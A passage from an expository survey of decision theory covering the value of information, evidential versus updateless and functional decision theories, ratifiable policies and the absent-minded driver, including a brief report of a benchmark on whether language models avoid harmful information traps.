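Ahmed and Salow give another case in which an agent can foresee that its later choice will be bad, this time without any predictor. An unmarked clock has one hand, which points to one of 60 positions, and a glance tells you the position only to within one step. Two bets are on sale for 60 cents each, one paying $1 if the position is odd and the other paying $1 if it is even. If the hand is at 53, a glance tells you that it is at 52, 53 or 54, so you think that "even" has probability 2/3, buy that bet and lose. The same happens at every position,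 so you do better not to look. You would also be safe if you could bind yourself not to bet before looking.

The case depends on your not knowing exactly what your evidence is. If you could tell that you had learned "52, 53 or 54" and not "51, 52 or 53", you could work out that the hand was at 53. Some philosophers would reject the example because they think people can always tell what their evidence is. Ahmed and Salow reply that the advice to look before leaping was supposed to be a platitude, and it isn't one if it rests on a disputed theory of perception.

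### Paying to spoil a signal

In their Torture case, Isaacs and Levinstein think EDT does something worse than refuse to look, because the agent pays only to make bad news less informative. No later choice is at stake, whereas in Optional Newcomb the agent pays to prevent a later choice that it already regards as a mistake.

John's captors have tossed a fair coin. They will torture him if it landed tails and release him unharmed if it landed heads. Before he learns the result, he goes through two rounds in a cell, and in each round a light flashes. If the coin landed tails, the light is red with probability 0.9 and green with probability 0.1. If it landed heads, these probabilities are reversed. Whenever John sees red, he may pay $1 to ensure that any later light will also be red. He then forgets the round. He is certain that he decides the same way every time he sees red. He now sees a red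 light and doesn't know which round it is.

If John is someone who doesn't pay, the red light gives tails a probability of 0.9. If he is someone who pays, the lights over the two rounds are either red and red or green and red. In the red-red case, only the first light carries information, and the probability of tails is 0.9. In the green-red case, the two lights cancel out, and the probability is 0.5. John can't tell which case he is in, so his probability of torture is between 0.5 and 0.9. Paying is therefore evidence of a lower probability of torture, so an EDT agent pays.

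But paying has no effect on the coin. Among 100 prisoners in John's position, about 50 will be tortured whatever they do. Here is how many red lights they see on average:

| | Red lights seen by those who will be tortured | Red lights seen by those who will go free | Share seen by those who will be tortured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody pays | 90 | 10 | 90% |
| Everybody pays | 94.5 | 14.5 | 86.7% |

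Paying produces nine extra red lights, divided equally between the two groups, so each red light is slightly weaker evidence. Isaacs and Levinstein compare this to a company that warns you the day before a migraine and, for an extra fee, also sends you false alarms. Each warning would be less worrying, but you would have just as many migraines.

In 1981 the philosopher David Lewis accused EDT of recommending "an irrational policy of managing the news". Isaacs and Levinstein think Newcomb's problem is poor evidence for this charge, because FDT and cohesive decision theory also recommend taking one box, for other reasons. Torture is better evidence, since EDT recommends paying and both CDT and FDT recommend against it. A favourite argument for EDT is that one-boxers end up richer than two-boxers. In Torture the same reasoning counts against EDT, because people who pay are tortured just as often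 as those who don't, and are poorer.

Isaacs and Levinstein admit that their original calculation depends on a disputed question about self-locating belief. According to the Relevance Limiting Thesis, evidence about where or when you are should not change your probabilities for what the world is like. On this view, John learns only that he sees red at least once. Whether or not he pays, this has probability 0.59, and the probability that it happens and the coin landed tails is 0.495. His probability of torture is then about 0.84 under both policies, so he keeps his dollar.

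Most specialists reject the thesis, but Isaacs and Levinstein offer a version of the example that avoids the dispute. A second coin toss decides which of the two lights is bright and which is dim, so John never has the same experience twice. On all the major theories of self-locating belief, his probability of torture is then 0.867 if he pays and 0.9 if he doesn't. The case against EDT therefore doesn't depend on rejecting the thesis.

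But it is a case against EDT combined with updating. Before any light flashes, John's probability of torture is 0.5 under either policy, and paying costs him $1.09 on average. An agent that conditions on its policy and uses that prior will refuse to pay, as it did in XOR blackmail. A defender of EDT might instead require that an act still look best once the agent is sure of doing it. Isaacs and Levinstein accept that this would probably change the verdict but are sceptical of such requirements, partly because they sometimes rule out every option.

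### More than one prior

An agent that judges each policy by its worst case over a set of priors can also have reason not to look. In the earlier example with a coin and two possible worlds, seeing heads made the agent switch from its bold plan, with a worst case of 3, to the steady one, with a worst case of 1.5. If it foresees this switch, it will give up as much as 1.5 units to settle its choice before the coin lands.

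*Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* (Iskandar, 2026) shows that free information is worth at least zero to such an agent if it can choose from all policies, including those that ignore the signal. This is because any action it could have taken without the signal is also available as a policy of taking that action whatever the signal, and the worst case is the same.

If the agent cannot ignore the signal, the signal's value can be negative. In Iskandar's example, retold here with coins, a bet pays 1 if two fair coins match and loses 1 if they differ. The coins either always match or always differ, and the agent has no idea which. Before seeing either coin, it can decline the bet and be sure of 0. Now suppose it sees one coin and must bet on one face and decline on the other. If the coins always differ, it will lose 1 half the time, so its worst-case expected payoff is −1/2,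 which is 1/2 less than it could guarantee before looking. If it could decline whatever the coin showed, it would lose nothing by looking.

Iskandar presents this as a counterpart to earlier work by Seamus Bradley and Katie Steele on agents who decide in sequence. The guarantee covers an agent that picks a policy in advance and keeps to it, but not one that will recalculate its worst case after looking, even if that agent is free to ignore the signal. In medical research, Iskandar's main concern, the analyst doesn't have to act on an inconclusive study, so the policies that ignore the evidence are available.

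Having many priors can also make information more valuable than it would be under any one of them. Suppose each of two actions pays 1 in its own state and −1 in the other, and the agent has no idea how likely the states are. Either action has a worst case of −1, and knowing the state guarantees 1, so the information is worth 2. For an agent with a single prior it is worth at most 1. (If the agent can also choose by tossing a fair coin, it can secure an expected 0 without the information, and the difference disappears.)

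Even an agent with a single prior may want to avoid evidence if it doesn't maximise expected utility. Many people prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million, but also prefer $1 million for certain to a gamble with a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Ahmed and Salow suppose that a number drawn from 1 to 100 determines the payoffs in each choice, and that the agent can first learn whether the number is 11 or lower. If it is, both choices become the same one, between a sure $1 million and a 10/11 chance of $5 million. If it isn't, the options in each pair pay the same. Someone with these preferences who learns that the number is 11 or lower will therefore be willing to switch to the option they now reject in at least one of the two choices, which gives them a reason not to look. Here too, they would lose nothing by choosing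 a policy in advance.

### When others know that you have looked

Jack Hirshleifer showed in 1971 that traders can be worse off if someone announces the outcome before they trade. *Seen Is Set in Stone* (Zhang, 2026) cites this result. Suppose one farmer will harvest 100 in a wet year and nothing in a dry one, a second farmer will do the reverse, and wet and dry years are equally likely. Each farmer's utility is the square root of what they end up with. If they agree to share, each gets 50 for certain, a utility of 7.07. If a perfect forecast comes out before they agree, the farmer who is about to have a harvest will no longer share, so each farmer's expected utility is 0.5 × 10 = 5.

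A farmer who saw the forecast in secret would gain from it, because they could share only when their own crop was going to fail, for an expected utility of 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 7.07 = 8.54. But if the neighbour knew about this, they would take any offer to share as a sign that the farmer's crop was going to fail and would refuse it, leaving both farmers back at 5. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) attributes failures of this kind in games to the loss of independence between acts and states. Part of the "state" each farmer faces is what the other will do, which depends on what the other believes about them. *What You Earn from What You Learn* (Berker, Anagnostides and colleagues, 2026) notes that a better memory can hurt players in a two-player game, but never a single decision maker.

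Commitment solves the farmers' problem only if others can see it. Once both have signed a contract to share, they can read the forecast without harm. A private resolution to share whatever the forecast shows would not reassure a neighbour who could not verify it, so a farmer might still do better by visibly avoiding the forecast.

### When looking changes the facts

Commitment doesn't help when looking itself causes the harm. Skyrms recalls a film in which Costello has to keep a match dry and, when asked whether it is still dry, says he has already lit it to make sure. No policy for what to do after the test can restore the match. Similarly, reading a plot summary can spoil a crime novel. One can preserve the theorem by counting the spoiled novel as a different option, as a commenter on *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* suggests, but the advice not to read the summary stays the same.

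Waiting for evidence can also do harm, even if the evidence is free. *Value of Information in Dynamic Decision Making* (Shaiderman and Solan, 2026) considers an observer who tracks a moving target, such as a submarine, and must finally say where it is. Each extra day brings another observation but also gives the submarine another day to move. From some starting points, the observer's chance of being right falls with every day of tracking.

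Zhang tested whether language models notice when looking is harmful. In each of 60 short stories, the model may read some records and then travel back in time once to change the past. Under one rule, reading only gives information. Under the other, which Zhang calls the lock, anything the model has read stays true, so the model can no longer make a change that contradicts it. The prompts for the two rules differ in one paragraph.

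In one story, a dance will take place only if a dragon head was loaded onto a van and the dancers go to the right gate. The model can go back and load the head itself, and a public notice names the gate. A photograph taken after the van left has a 70% chance of showing the head still on its stand. A model that reads the notice, ignores the photograph and loads the head is certain to succeed. If it looks at the photograph first, the lock cuts its chance of success to 30%.

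Thirty of the stories contain a trap like this photograph. In another fifteen, the model must read a record to do well, and in the last fifteen, the record is worth reading despite what reading it locks. Five models played 20,520 episodes in total. The table shows how often each model read the trap and how often it succeeded under the lock without reminders. The best possible policy succeeded in 91% of those episodes.

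| Model | Trap read, no lock | Trap read, lock | Lock, one reminder in the rule | Lock, reminder on every record | Success, lock |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Flash | 36 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 89 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 43 | 28 | 14 | 3 | 82 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 48 | 39 | 27 | 6 | 76 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 41 | 56 | 27 | 1 | 67 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 79 | 72 | 71 | 70 | 45 |

Only DeepSeek Flash reliably avoided the traps. Sonnet read them more often when they were harmful than when they were not. But Haiku, Luna and Sonnet seem to have understood the rule. When a trap had locked a change they needed, Haiku and Luna hardly ever attempted it, and Sonnet usually said that the attempt would fail. In one story, Haiku worked out that it had a 60% chance of success if it travelled at once, and that one possible result of reading a photograph would make succeeding impossible. It then read the photograph,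 which reduced its chance to 30%. It had not compared the values of reading first and leaving at once, which it would have done if it had compared whole policies.

The reminder was only that reading a record can make some changes impossible, which already follows from the rule. Placing it once in the rule removed between a third and a half of the trap reads by Haiku, Luna and Sonnet. Attaching it to every record removed most of them, and notes naming exactly what each record locked did no better. These three models still read the records they needed in at least 95% of episodes, so they had not simply become reluctant to read. Neither the reminder nor the notes helped GPT-4o-mini, a much older model.

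The exact rates depend on the wording. When Zhang paraphrased the lock rule, Sonnet's rate of trap reading rose to 77% and Luna's fell to 25%. The stories also state outright that reading has consequences, which is rare in real tasks. Zhang suggests that warnings for deployed AI agents might work better in the description of each tool than in the general instructions, but has not tested this.

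## How choices under different observations affect one another

An agent could be updateless one observation at a time. When it sees the neighbour's barn burn, it would ask which response to the fire has the higher ex ante value, and leave its other choices until they come up. This takes much less work than comparing whole policies, and it gives the right answer in the barn case and in counterfactual mugging. But it can miss the best policy when the right response to one observation depends on what the agent would do after another.

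### Wei Dai's coordination game

Wei Dai, who devised updateless decision theory (UDT), found this flaw in the original version in 2010. In Dai's example, Omega copies you and numbers the copies 1 and 2. Each copy sees its own number and chooses A or B without talking to the other. If they choose differently, each gets $10. Otherwise they get nothing.

McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, gives short formal definitions of the original theory and its replacement. An agent using the original, now known as UDT 1.0, receives an input X and values each possible output Y by

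EU_X(Y) = Σ_E M(X, Y, E) U(E).

Here E is a complete history of everything the agent cares about, and U(E) is its utility. M, the agent's "mathematical intuition", gives the probability that E would happen if the agent returned Y on input X. The agent returns the output with the highest value. Like an FDT agent, it uses X only to identify which output to vary.

To apply this rule, copy 1 needs a view about what its choice implies for copy 2. If choosing A implies that copy 2 also chooses A, then by symmetry choosing B implies that copy 2 chooses B, and both options look worthless, although the game can be won. If instead each choice implies that copy 2 makes the opposite choice, both options look worth $10, and copy 1 might as well choose A. But copy 2 reasons the same way and also chooses A, so they get nothing.

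Dai's replacement, UDT 1.1, chooses the whole map f from inputs to outputs:

EU(f) = Σ_E M(f, E) U(E).

The agent finds the map f* with the highest value and then returns f*(X). In Dai's game, the two maps that give both numbers the same letter are worth nothing. The other two, "A on 1 and B on 2" and its reverse, are worth $10. Since the copies run the same program, they break the tie in the same way, pick the same map and give different answers. Two agents with different programs might break the tie differently and lose. (Agents with different goals raise further problems, which a later section discusses.)

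Sharing a goal is therefore not enough. Dai (2002) had already made a similar point by imagining two copies of a person choosing prizes for the original. One copy chooses between a good television and a worse one, and the other chooses between a stereo and a television. The copies have the same preferences, but they still need game theory because their decisions interact. The stereo is presumably worth more if the first copy has chosen the good television.

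*UDT1.01*, a sequence of forum posts about making UDT practical to compute, treats the agent under each observation as a separate player in one game. Players who update have different goals because each cares only about its own branch, as in counterfactual mugging. Under UDT 1.0, all the players want the same thing, but each chooses as if the others were deciding independently, so they can get stuck in one equilibrium when another would be better for all of them.

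### Is UDT 1.1 needed?

One defence of UDT 1.0 is that it wins Dai's game if M is chosen well. Suppose copy 1 is certain that copy 2 will choose B, whatever copy 1 does. Then copy 1 expects $10 from A and nothing from B, so it chooses A. If copy 2 is certain that copy 1 will choose A, it chooses B, and both predictions are correct. One could require M's predictions to be certain and to be correct both about what actually happens and about what would happen if someone changed only the output in question. In Dai's game, every M that meets these conditions leads to a win.

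Critics reply that this amounts to writing the plan into M. The problem gives the copies no reason to be certain of one of the two winning arrangements rather than the other, and a general method for estimating probabilities would presumably leave them unsure.

The defence also fails in other games. LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory* describes an agent that sees the result of a coin toss and asks for either $10 or $20. The experimenters simulate what it would have asked for had the coin landed the other way, and pay nothing if the two answers differ. An agent that is certain it would have asked for $10 does best to ask for $10. Its belief is then correct and meets all three conditions, but it gets $10 when it could have had $20. UDT 1.0 can make this mistake, depending on its prior, while UDT 1.1 always asks for $20. An agent that expected its two answers to match, whichever amount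 it chose, would also ask for $20, but with the same expectation it would lose Dai's game.

Yudkowsky and Soares prefer a version of FDT that chooses whole policies. They leave it out of their main account because, as far as they could tell, it matters only in dilemmas with several agents. But the coin game has one agent and a simulation. Dai's game can also be told with one person, who wakes on two days in rooms of different colours, can't remember the other day, and wins by pressing a different button each time. In another version, the person wakes only once, and a predictor works out which button they would have pressed in the other room.

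Defenders of the claim now make the weaker claim that policies matter only in problems that one could recast as several agents needing to coordinate before they observe anything. This is plausible, but it rules out much less than the original claim, because any agent with several possible observations can be recast as several agents.

UDT 1.1 may also be needed where no coordination problem exists. Suppose an experimenter tells each of two players which button to press. Both get $500 if both obey, $100 if only one does, and nothing if neither does. Obeying is better whatever the other player does. But a UDT 1.0 agent that acts only on what it can prove about its own output may be unable to prove how much it would get by obeying, since the payoff also depends on a player who may have received a different instruction. An agent that assigns probabilities to the other player's choice avoids this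 difficulty, so the problem lies in one way of implementing UDT 1.0 rather than in the general idea.

### When separate choices are enough

We can see what goes wrong in the coin game by comparing it with a version in which the agent simply gets what it asks for.

| Request after heads | Request after tails | Ex ante value, no catch | Ex ante value, with the catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | $10 | $10 | $10 |
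| $10 | $20 | $15 | $0 |
| $20 | $10 | $15 | $0 |
| $20 | $20 | $20 | $20 |

Without the catch, asking for $20 instead of $10 after heads raises the policy's value by $5, whatever the agent does after tails. With the catch, the same change lowers the value by $10 if the agent asks for $10 after tails, and raises it by $20 if the agent asks for $20 after tails. Always asking for $10 is then a local optimum, because changing either choice alone lowers the value, even though changing both to $20 would double it.

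Let x and y be the probabilities of asking for $20 after heads and after tails. The values in dollars are

no catch: 10 + 5x + 5y

with the catch: 10 − 10x − 10y + 30xy.

The first expression is affine, meaning that it is a constant plus a multiple of each probability. In general, a policy's ex ante value is affine if

V(π) = c + Σ_o Σ_a w(o, a) π(a | o),

where π(a | o) is the probability of action a after observation o, and w(o, a) measures what that action contributes, including its effects elsewhere. Each term involves only one entry of the policy, so the agent can take the action with the highest w(o, a) after each observation and be sure of the best policy. UDT 1.0 is then enough.

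In the second expression, the term 30xy makes the two choices interact. Raising x helps only if y is above 1/3. A UDT 1.0 agent that treats its two answers as independent will therefore ask for $20 only if it thinks the probability that it would have done so had the coin landed the other way is above 1/3.

An affine problem may not be separable in the earlier sense. Being willing to help rebuild the neighbour's barn changes a policy's value by P(A)k − P(B)c, whatever the rest of the policy is. This makes the problem affine, so UDT 1.0 solves it, but updating does not. Choosing by the prior and choosing a whole policy therefore correct different faults.

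UDT 1.0 can work even when a problem is not affine. With the transparent boxes, taking the $1,000 when box B is empty adds $10 to the value of a policy that leaves the $1,000 when box B is full, and $990 to the value of one that takes it. The gain depends on what the policy does when box B is full, but it is positive either way.

Economists and control engineers study the same question in team theory, where several people share one goal but have different information. Yüksel and Saldi's *Convex Analysis in Decentralized Stochastic Control, Strategic Measures, and Optimal Solutions* (2017) distinguishes a "team-optimal" policy, which no other policy beats, from a "person-by-person optimal" one, which no member can improve by changing only their own part. A result that goes back to Roy Radner shows that the two coincide if no member's action affects what another member observes, the team's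 cost is a smooth, convex function of everyone's actions, and some technical conditions hold. A policy that passes a local test for each member is then the best for the team, because there are no inferior local optima.

One example in the dispute over UDT 1.1 has this shape. An agent learns whether a mathematical claim is true and then either acts or does nothing. It acts with probability x if the claim is false and y if it is true. A predictor knows both probabilities and gives the agent a utility of x − 100(x − y)². The best policy is always to act, for a utility of 1. If the agent starts from never acting, changing only x to 1 gives −99 and changing only y to 1 gives −100, so an agent that considers only definite actions seems to be stuck. But if it can adjust the probabilities, raising x slightly helps, then raising y to match helps, and repeating these steps leads it to always acting.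 The coin game has two separate local maxima, so small adjustments don't lead the agent away from always asking for $10. Yüksel and Saldi warn that it is generally difficult to tell whether a team problem is convex.

### How much there is to know

Choosing the whole policy avoids these traps, but the number of policies grows extremely fast. In *UDT1.01*, an agent receives observations one after another and can act between them. A history is the string of observations so far, and a policy gives an action for every history the agent might face. With two possible observations at each step and two actions, an agent that plays for three steps has seven possible histories and 128 policies. With ten steps, there are 1,023 histories and about 10^308 policies.

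The environment is equally unwieldy. It must specify the probability of each next observation after each history, and this may depend on the entire policy. If |A| is the number of actions, |O| the number of observations and n the number of steps, a complete description takes roughly

|A|^(|O|^n) × |O|^(n+1)

numbers. This is double exponential, because n appears in the exponent of an exponent. No clever search can avoid the problem in general, since an environment could reward exactly one policy and punish all the others. UDT 1.1 also needs all this information about the environment before it starts, and the definition doesn't explain where the information comes from.

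The sequence therefore restricts attention to "locally affine" environments. After every history, the probabilities of the next observation must be an affine function of the policy. The effect of changing one entry is then the same whatever the other entries are, so a description needs only the effect of each choice on what happens after each history. This takes roughly

|A| × |O|^(2n+1)

numbers, which is merely exponential. For two actions, two observations and ten steps, the total falls from a number with 312 digits to about four million.

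If the agent has a default policy, many environments that aren't affine can be approximated by affine ones by taking the tangent at that policy. Suppose a Newcomb predictor runs two independent simulations of the agent and fills the box only if both one-box. If the agent one-boxes with probability p, the box is full with probability p². Near p = 1, this is close to the tangent, 2p − 1. But at p = 0 the tangent gives −1, which isn't a probability. This can't happen in a *strongly* locally affine environment, because the approximation must give valid probabilities for every policy.

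### Influence and early commitments

In an affine environment, one can put a number on how much a choice in one situation matters to another. Suppose there are two actions and two observations, each labelled 0 and 1. Let π(h) be the probability of taking action 1 after history h. The probability that the next observation after history b is 1 can then be written as

c_b + Σ_h s_b(h) π(h).

The influence of h on b is m_b(h), the absolute value of s_b(h). An influence of 0.03 means that switching the action at h changes the probability of the next observation after b by three percentage points. h may come later than b or lie on a different branch, because a predictor may respond to what the agent would do at h. In the transparent boxes problem with a 99% accurate predictor, the choice on seeing a full box has an influence of 0.98 on whether the box is full, and the choice on seeing an empty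 box has none.

This gives a rule of thumb for when an agent should choose based on its present situation. Let μ(h) be the probability of reaching h. The agent's choice at h affects its ex ante value through what follows from h, with weight μ(h), and through what a predictor does at the start, with weight m_start(h). If μ(h) is greater than m_start(h), the agent should usually focus on making the present situation go well. If μ(h) is smaller, the effect on the start usually matters more. An influence on some other situation b counts only in proportion to the probability of b, so its weight is μ(b) × m_b(h).

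The rule ignores how much the agent can gain or lose in each situation. When the neighbour's barn burns, the agent's choice changes the chance of help in the other branch by 0.7, and that branch has probability 0.05, so the influence has a weight of 0.035. The present situation has probability 0.2, so under the rule the agent should refuse to help. But the best policy is to help, because the agent gains far more from receiving help than it loses by giving it.

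Influence also makes a common worry about updatelessness precise. An agent that chooses its policy at the start chooses when it knows least, so a foolish early commitment might bind it forever. Suppose its prior gives some weight to an environment that rewards one policy and punishes any departure from it. However much the agent later observes, it can still believe that its situation exists only as someone's prediction, and that departing from the policy would do great harm at the start. Each longer history is less probable than the one before, but the influence stays high everywhere, so the agent always keeps to its early policy.

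An agent outgrows its early commitments if, along every endless history, the average of

m_b(hᵢ) / μ(hᵢ)

over the first n steps tends to zero as n grows, for every fixed b. Here hᵢ is the history's first i observations. The ratio is at least 1 whenever influence matches or exceeds probability, so the share of steps at which this happens can't be greater than the average. The agent may still defer to its earlier self now and then, but in a shrinking proportion of its choices.

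Strongly affine environments have a slightly different guarantee, which is that the total influence on any observation can't exceed 1. This total equals the difference between the highest and lowest probabilities that any policy gives the observation, and both lie between 0 and 1. The limit rules out the environment that punishes every departure. It also means that, on average, the agent reaches at most one situation whose influence on the start is at least as great as the situation's probability. The expected number of such situations is the sum of their probabilities, which can't exceed the sum of their influences.

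An unlucky agent could still defer for ever. Suppose each observation is 0 or 1 with equal chance, so a run of t zeros has probability 1/2ᵗ, and suppose the choice after each such run has an influence of 1/2ᵗ on the start. The influences add up to exactly 1, as the condition allows. But if the agent sees only zeros, the influence of its choice equals the probability of the run at every step. The guarantee also depends on the environment being strongly affine, which the tangent approximation doesn't ensure.

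### Affine probabilities with interacting choices

Even if every observation's probability is affine in the policy, expected utility may not be. With the transparent boxes, let x be the probability of leaving the $1,000 when box B is full, and y the probability of leaving it when box B is empty. The box is full with probability 0.01 + 0.98x, which is affine. But the policy's value is

(0.01 + 0.98x) × ($1,001,000 − $1,000x) + (0.99 − 0.98x) × $1,000(1 − y),

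which multiplies x by itself and by y. The policy affects both the chance of reaching a situation and what the agent does there, and the value depends on the product of the two. The choices happen not to conflict in this case, but they can in others. In the Surprise Game, which the next section works through, a similar product makes a randomised policy the best one.

So UDT 1.0 can miss the best policy even in a strongly affine environment. As a fallback, *UDT1.01* proposes looking for a good local optimum instead of the global one. The agent starts from a guess about its whole policy and makes the better action under each observation a little more likely. In the coin game with the catch, an agent that starts with a 0.5 chance of asking for $20 on each side of the coin ends up always asking for $20, while one that starts with a 0.2 chance ends up always asking for $10.

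The hope is that such traps are rare when a policy has many entries, just as neural network training usually works well although nothing guarantees that it will find the best network. This comparison is encouraging but isn't a proof. A full algorithm was planned for the eighth of the sequence's ten parts, but the index lists only the first five.

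## Policies an agent would not want to depart from

An agent may want to abandon even the policy with the highest ex ante value. Once the agent is sure which policy it follows, it can work out how predictors and copies have responded, and with those responses held fixed, another action may do better. Philosophers call a policy ratifiable if the agent would not want to depart from it even after this reasoning.

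### Ratifiable policies

Richard Jeffrey introduced ratifiability in the 1983 edition of *The Logic of Decision*, hoping to show that an evidential theory could recommend taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem. Let q(a, π) be the expected utility of taking action a on this occasion, given that the agent's policy is π and everything that depends on the policy has responded to π. The policy π is ratifiable if every action it takes with positive probability maximizes q(a, π) over all actions a.

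In the Surprise Game, an agent can accept a safe 0.5 or fight a monster. The fight is worth 1 if the monster is unprepared and 0 if it is prepared. The monster is prepared with probability p, the same probability with which the agent fights. The ex ante value is

V(p) = (1 − p) × 0.5 + p × (1 − p) = 0.5 + 0.5p − p²,

so the best policy is to fight with probability 1/4, which is worth 9/16.

Suppose the agent is sure that it follows this policy. The monster is then unprepared with probability 3/4, so fighting is worth 0.75 and the safe option 0.5. The agent would rather fight for certain, so its policy is not ratifiable. In general, fighting is worth 1 − p, so the agent prefers to fight if p is below 1/2, prefers the safe option if p is above 1/2, and is indifferent at 1/2. The only ratifiable policy is therefore p = 1/2, which is worth 0.5, the same as never fighting.

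### Why randomising guarantees a ratifiable policy

A ratifiable policy is a kind of fixed point. The best responses to a policy π are the policies that use only actions that are best given π, and π is ratifiable if it is a best response to itself. In the Surprise Game, the best response is p = 1 to any p below 1/2 and p = 0 to any p above 1/2. At p = 1/2, every policy is a best response, including p = 1/2 itself.

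If the agent could not randomise, it would have no ratifiable policy here, because the best response to never fighting is to fight, and the best response to fighting is not to. If it can randomise, it has a ratifiable policy at p = 1/2. On a graph of best responses, a vertical segment at that point joins the line at height 1 to the line at height 0, so it must cross the diagonal where input and output are equal.

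In 1941 Shizuo Kakutani proved that such a crossing exists under quite general conditions. Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, use his theorem to show that a ratifiable policy always exists if the world's response varies continuously with the policy. The theorem applies because any mixture of two policies is also a policy, and any mixture of two best actions is also best. Continuity also ensures that a policy that is a best response to policies arbitrarily close to a given policy is a best response to that policy too.

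Cooper and colleagues describe a case in which the predictor's response is not continuous in the agent's probability of drinking. An agent receives a bottle of wine. The day before, a predictor poisoned the wine if it forecast that the agent would drink with any probability above zero. Drinking good wine is worth 1, drinking poisoned wine −100, and not drinking 0. If the agent is sure that it never drinks, the wine is safe, so it should drink. If it has any chance of drinking, the wine is poisoned, so it should not drink. Therefore no policy is ratifiable, even if the agent can randomise.

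The table compares ratifiable policies with the best ones, including in three problems from Bell and colleagues. In their version of Newcomb's problem, the agent gets 10 or 0 for one-boxing and 15 or 5 for two-boxing, and the predictor predicts one-boxing with the same probability that the agent one-boxes. In Death in Damascus, the agent chooses between two cities and gets 10 if Death, who can predict the agent's policy, goes to the other one. In the coordination game, two players who follow the same policy get 2 each if both choose A, 1 each if both choose B, and nothing if their choices differ.

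| Problem | Ratifiable policies and their values | Best policy and its value |
|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | two-box: 5 | one-box: 10 |
| Death in Damascus | each city with probability 1/2: 5 | the same |
| Coordination game | always A: 2; always B: 1; A with probability 1/3: 0.67 | always A: 2 |
| Surprise Game | fight with probability 1/2: 0.5 | fight with probability 1/4: 0.56 |
| Poisoned wine | none | never drink: 0 |

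Ratifiability evidently tests a policy's stability, not its quality. It can exclude the best policy and, as in the coordination game, admit a mixed policy that is worse than either of the options it mixes. Isaacs and Levinstein also object that such requirements sometimes rule out every option. Kakutani's theorem answers this objection only for agents who can randomise and who face a continuous response.

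### If the agent might be the simulation

The gap between the best policy and the ratifiable one in the Surprise Game comes from treating the monster's state as fixed. Suppose the monster simulates the agent once and gets ready if the simulated agent fights. The agent can't tell whether it is the original or the simulation, so it gives each a probability of 1/2, and it cares about what happens to the original whichever one it is.

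If the agent is the original, fighting gains it 0.5 − p compared with the safe option. If it is the simulation, fighting makes the monster prepared, which costs the original 1 whenever the original fights, for an expected loss of p. The overall advantage of fighting is

½ × (0.5 − p) − ½ × p = 0.25 − p.

This is zero at p = 1/4, so the ex ante optimal policy is now the only ratifiable one. The agent still reasons causally, and only its beliefs about where it might be have changed.

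This works only if the agent assigns the right probability to being the simulation. If it assigns probability c, it settles on fighting with probability p = (1 − c)/2. With c = 0, it fights half the time, as before. With c = 1/3, it fights a third of the time and gets a value of 0.556 instead of 0.5625.

The result also depends on what a simulated agent wants. If it cared only about its own experiences, it would have no reason to protect the original agent, and the argument would fail.

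### The absent-minded driver

*On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 1997) identifies a similar conflict in a problem without a predictor. A man in a bar is planning his drive home along a highway. The first exit leads to a disastrous area, worth 0. The second leads home, worth 4. If he passes both, he spends the night in a motel, worth 1. The exits look alike, and when he reaches one he won't remember whether he has already passed the other. Economists use the term absentmindedness for cases like this, where an agent can be in the same situation twice without knowing it.

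Since he can't tell the exits apart, his policy is a single probability p of continuing. Its ex ante value is

V(p) = 4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p².

Always exiting is worth 0, always continuing 1, and tossing a fair coin 1.25. The best policy is to continue with probability 2/3, which is worth 4/3.

Now he reaches an exit. With this policy, he reaches the first exit on every trip and the second on two trips out of three. He therefore gives the first exit a probability of 1/(1 + 2/3) = 0.6. If he now asks which p he would like to follow from here on, the expected payoff is

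0.6 × (4p − 3p²) + 0.4 × (4 − 3p),

and the best p is 1/3. Yet he always knew that he would reach an exit, and his preferences have not changed. Piccione and Rubinstein called this a paradox. It is also bad advice, because a driver who continued with probability 1/3 at both exits would average only 1.

Aumann, Hart and Perry, in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, published in the same journal issue, replied that planning and acting involve different considerations but are not inconsistent. The calculation above lets the driver change what he does at both exits, while keeping the 0.6 that was correct only for his old policy. But at an exit he controls only the turn in front of him. Suppose he takes it as given that he continues with probability 2/3 at the other exit. His options are then worth

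exit: 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 4 = 1.6

continue: 0.6 × (⅔ × 1 + ⅓ × 4) + 0.4 × 1 = 1.6.

He is indifferent, so he has no reason to depart from his plan. Piccione and Rubinstein reach the same result later in their paper, when they treat the driver at each exit as a separate self who cannot change what the other self does.

The 0.6 is a self-locating belief, and philosophers disagree about how to form such beliefs. The standard test case is Sleeping Beauty. Researchers put her to sleep and toss a fair coin. They wake her once if it lands heads and twice if it lands tails, erasing her memory of the first waking before the second. "Thirders" say she should assign heads a probability of 1/3 when she wakes, because a third of all wakings follow heads. "Halfers" say the probability is still 1/2, because she was certain to wake in either case.

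The driver who counts visits to each exit reasons like a thirder. A halfer would think that he exits at the first turning on a third of trips, and that reaching an exit is no evidence about whether this is one of those trips. He would divide the remaining 2/3 equally between the two exits, giving the first a total of 2/3. Continuing then has an expected value of 1.67 and exiting 1.33, so he would depart from the best policy. If he reasons causally, the only policy he would not depart from is to continue with probability 0.74. This is worth 1.316, only slightly less than the best policy is worth, but it shows that causal reasoning supports the best policy only when combined with suitable beliefs.

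### Why the best policy is always an equilibrium

Generalised thirding extends the driver's rule to any problem. The agent gives each situation s a probability in proportion to how often it expects to be there:

P(s | π) = E[#(s) | π] / Σ_s′ E[#(s′) | π],

where #(s) is the number of times s occurs. An equilibrium, in what follows, is a policy that is ratifiable for a causal agent with these beliefs.

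For the driver, the advantage of continuing over exiting is (4 − 6p)/(1 + p). The numerator is the slope of V(p), and the denominator is the number of exits he expects to reach. Since the denominator is positive, the causal comparison at the exit favours continuing exactly when a small increase in p would raise the value of the whole policy.

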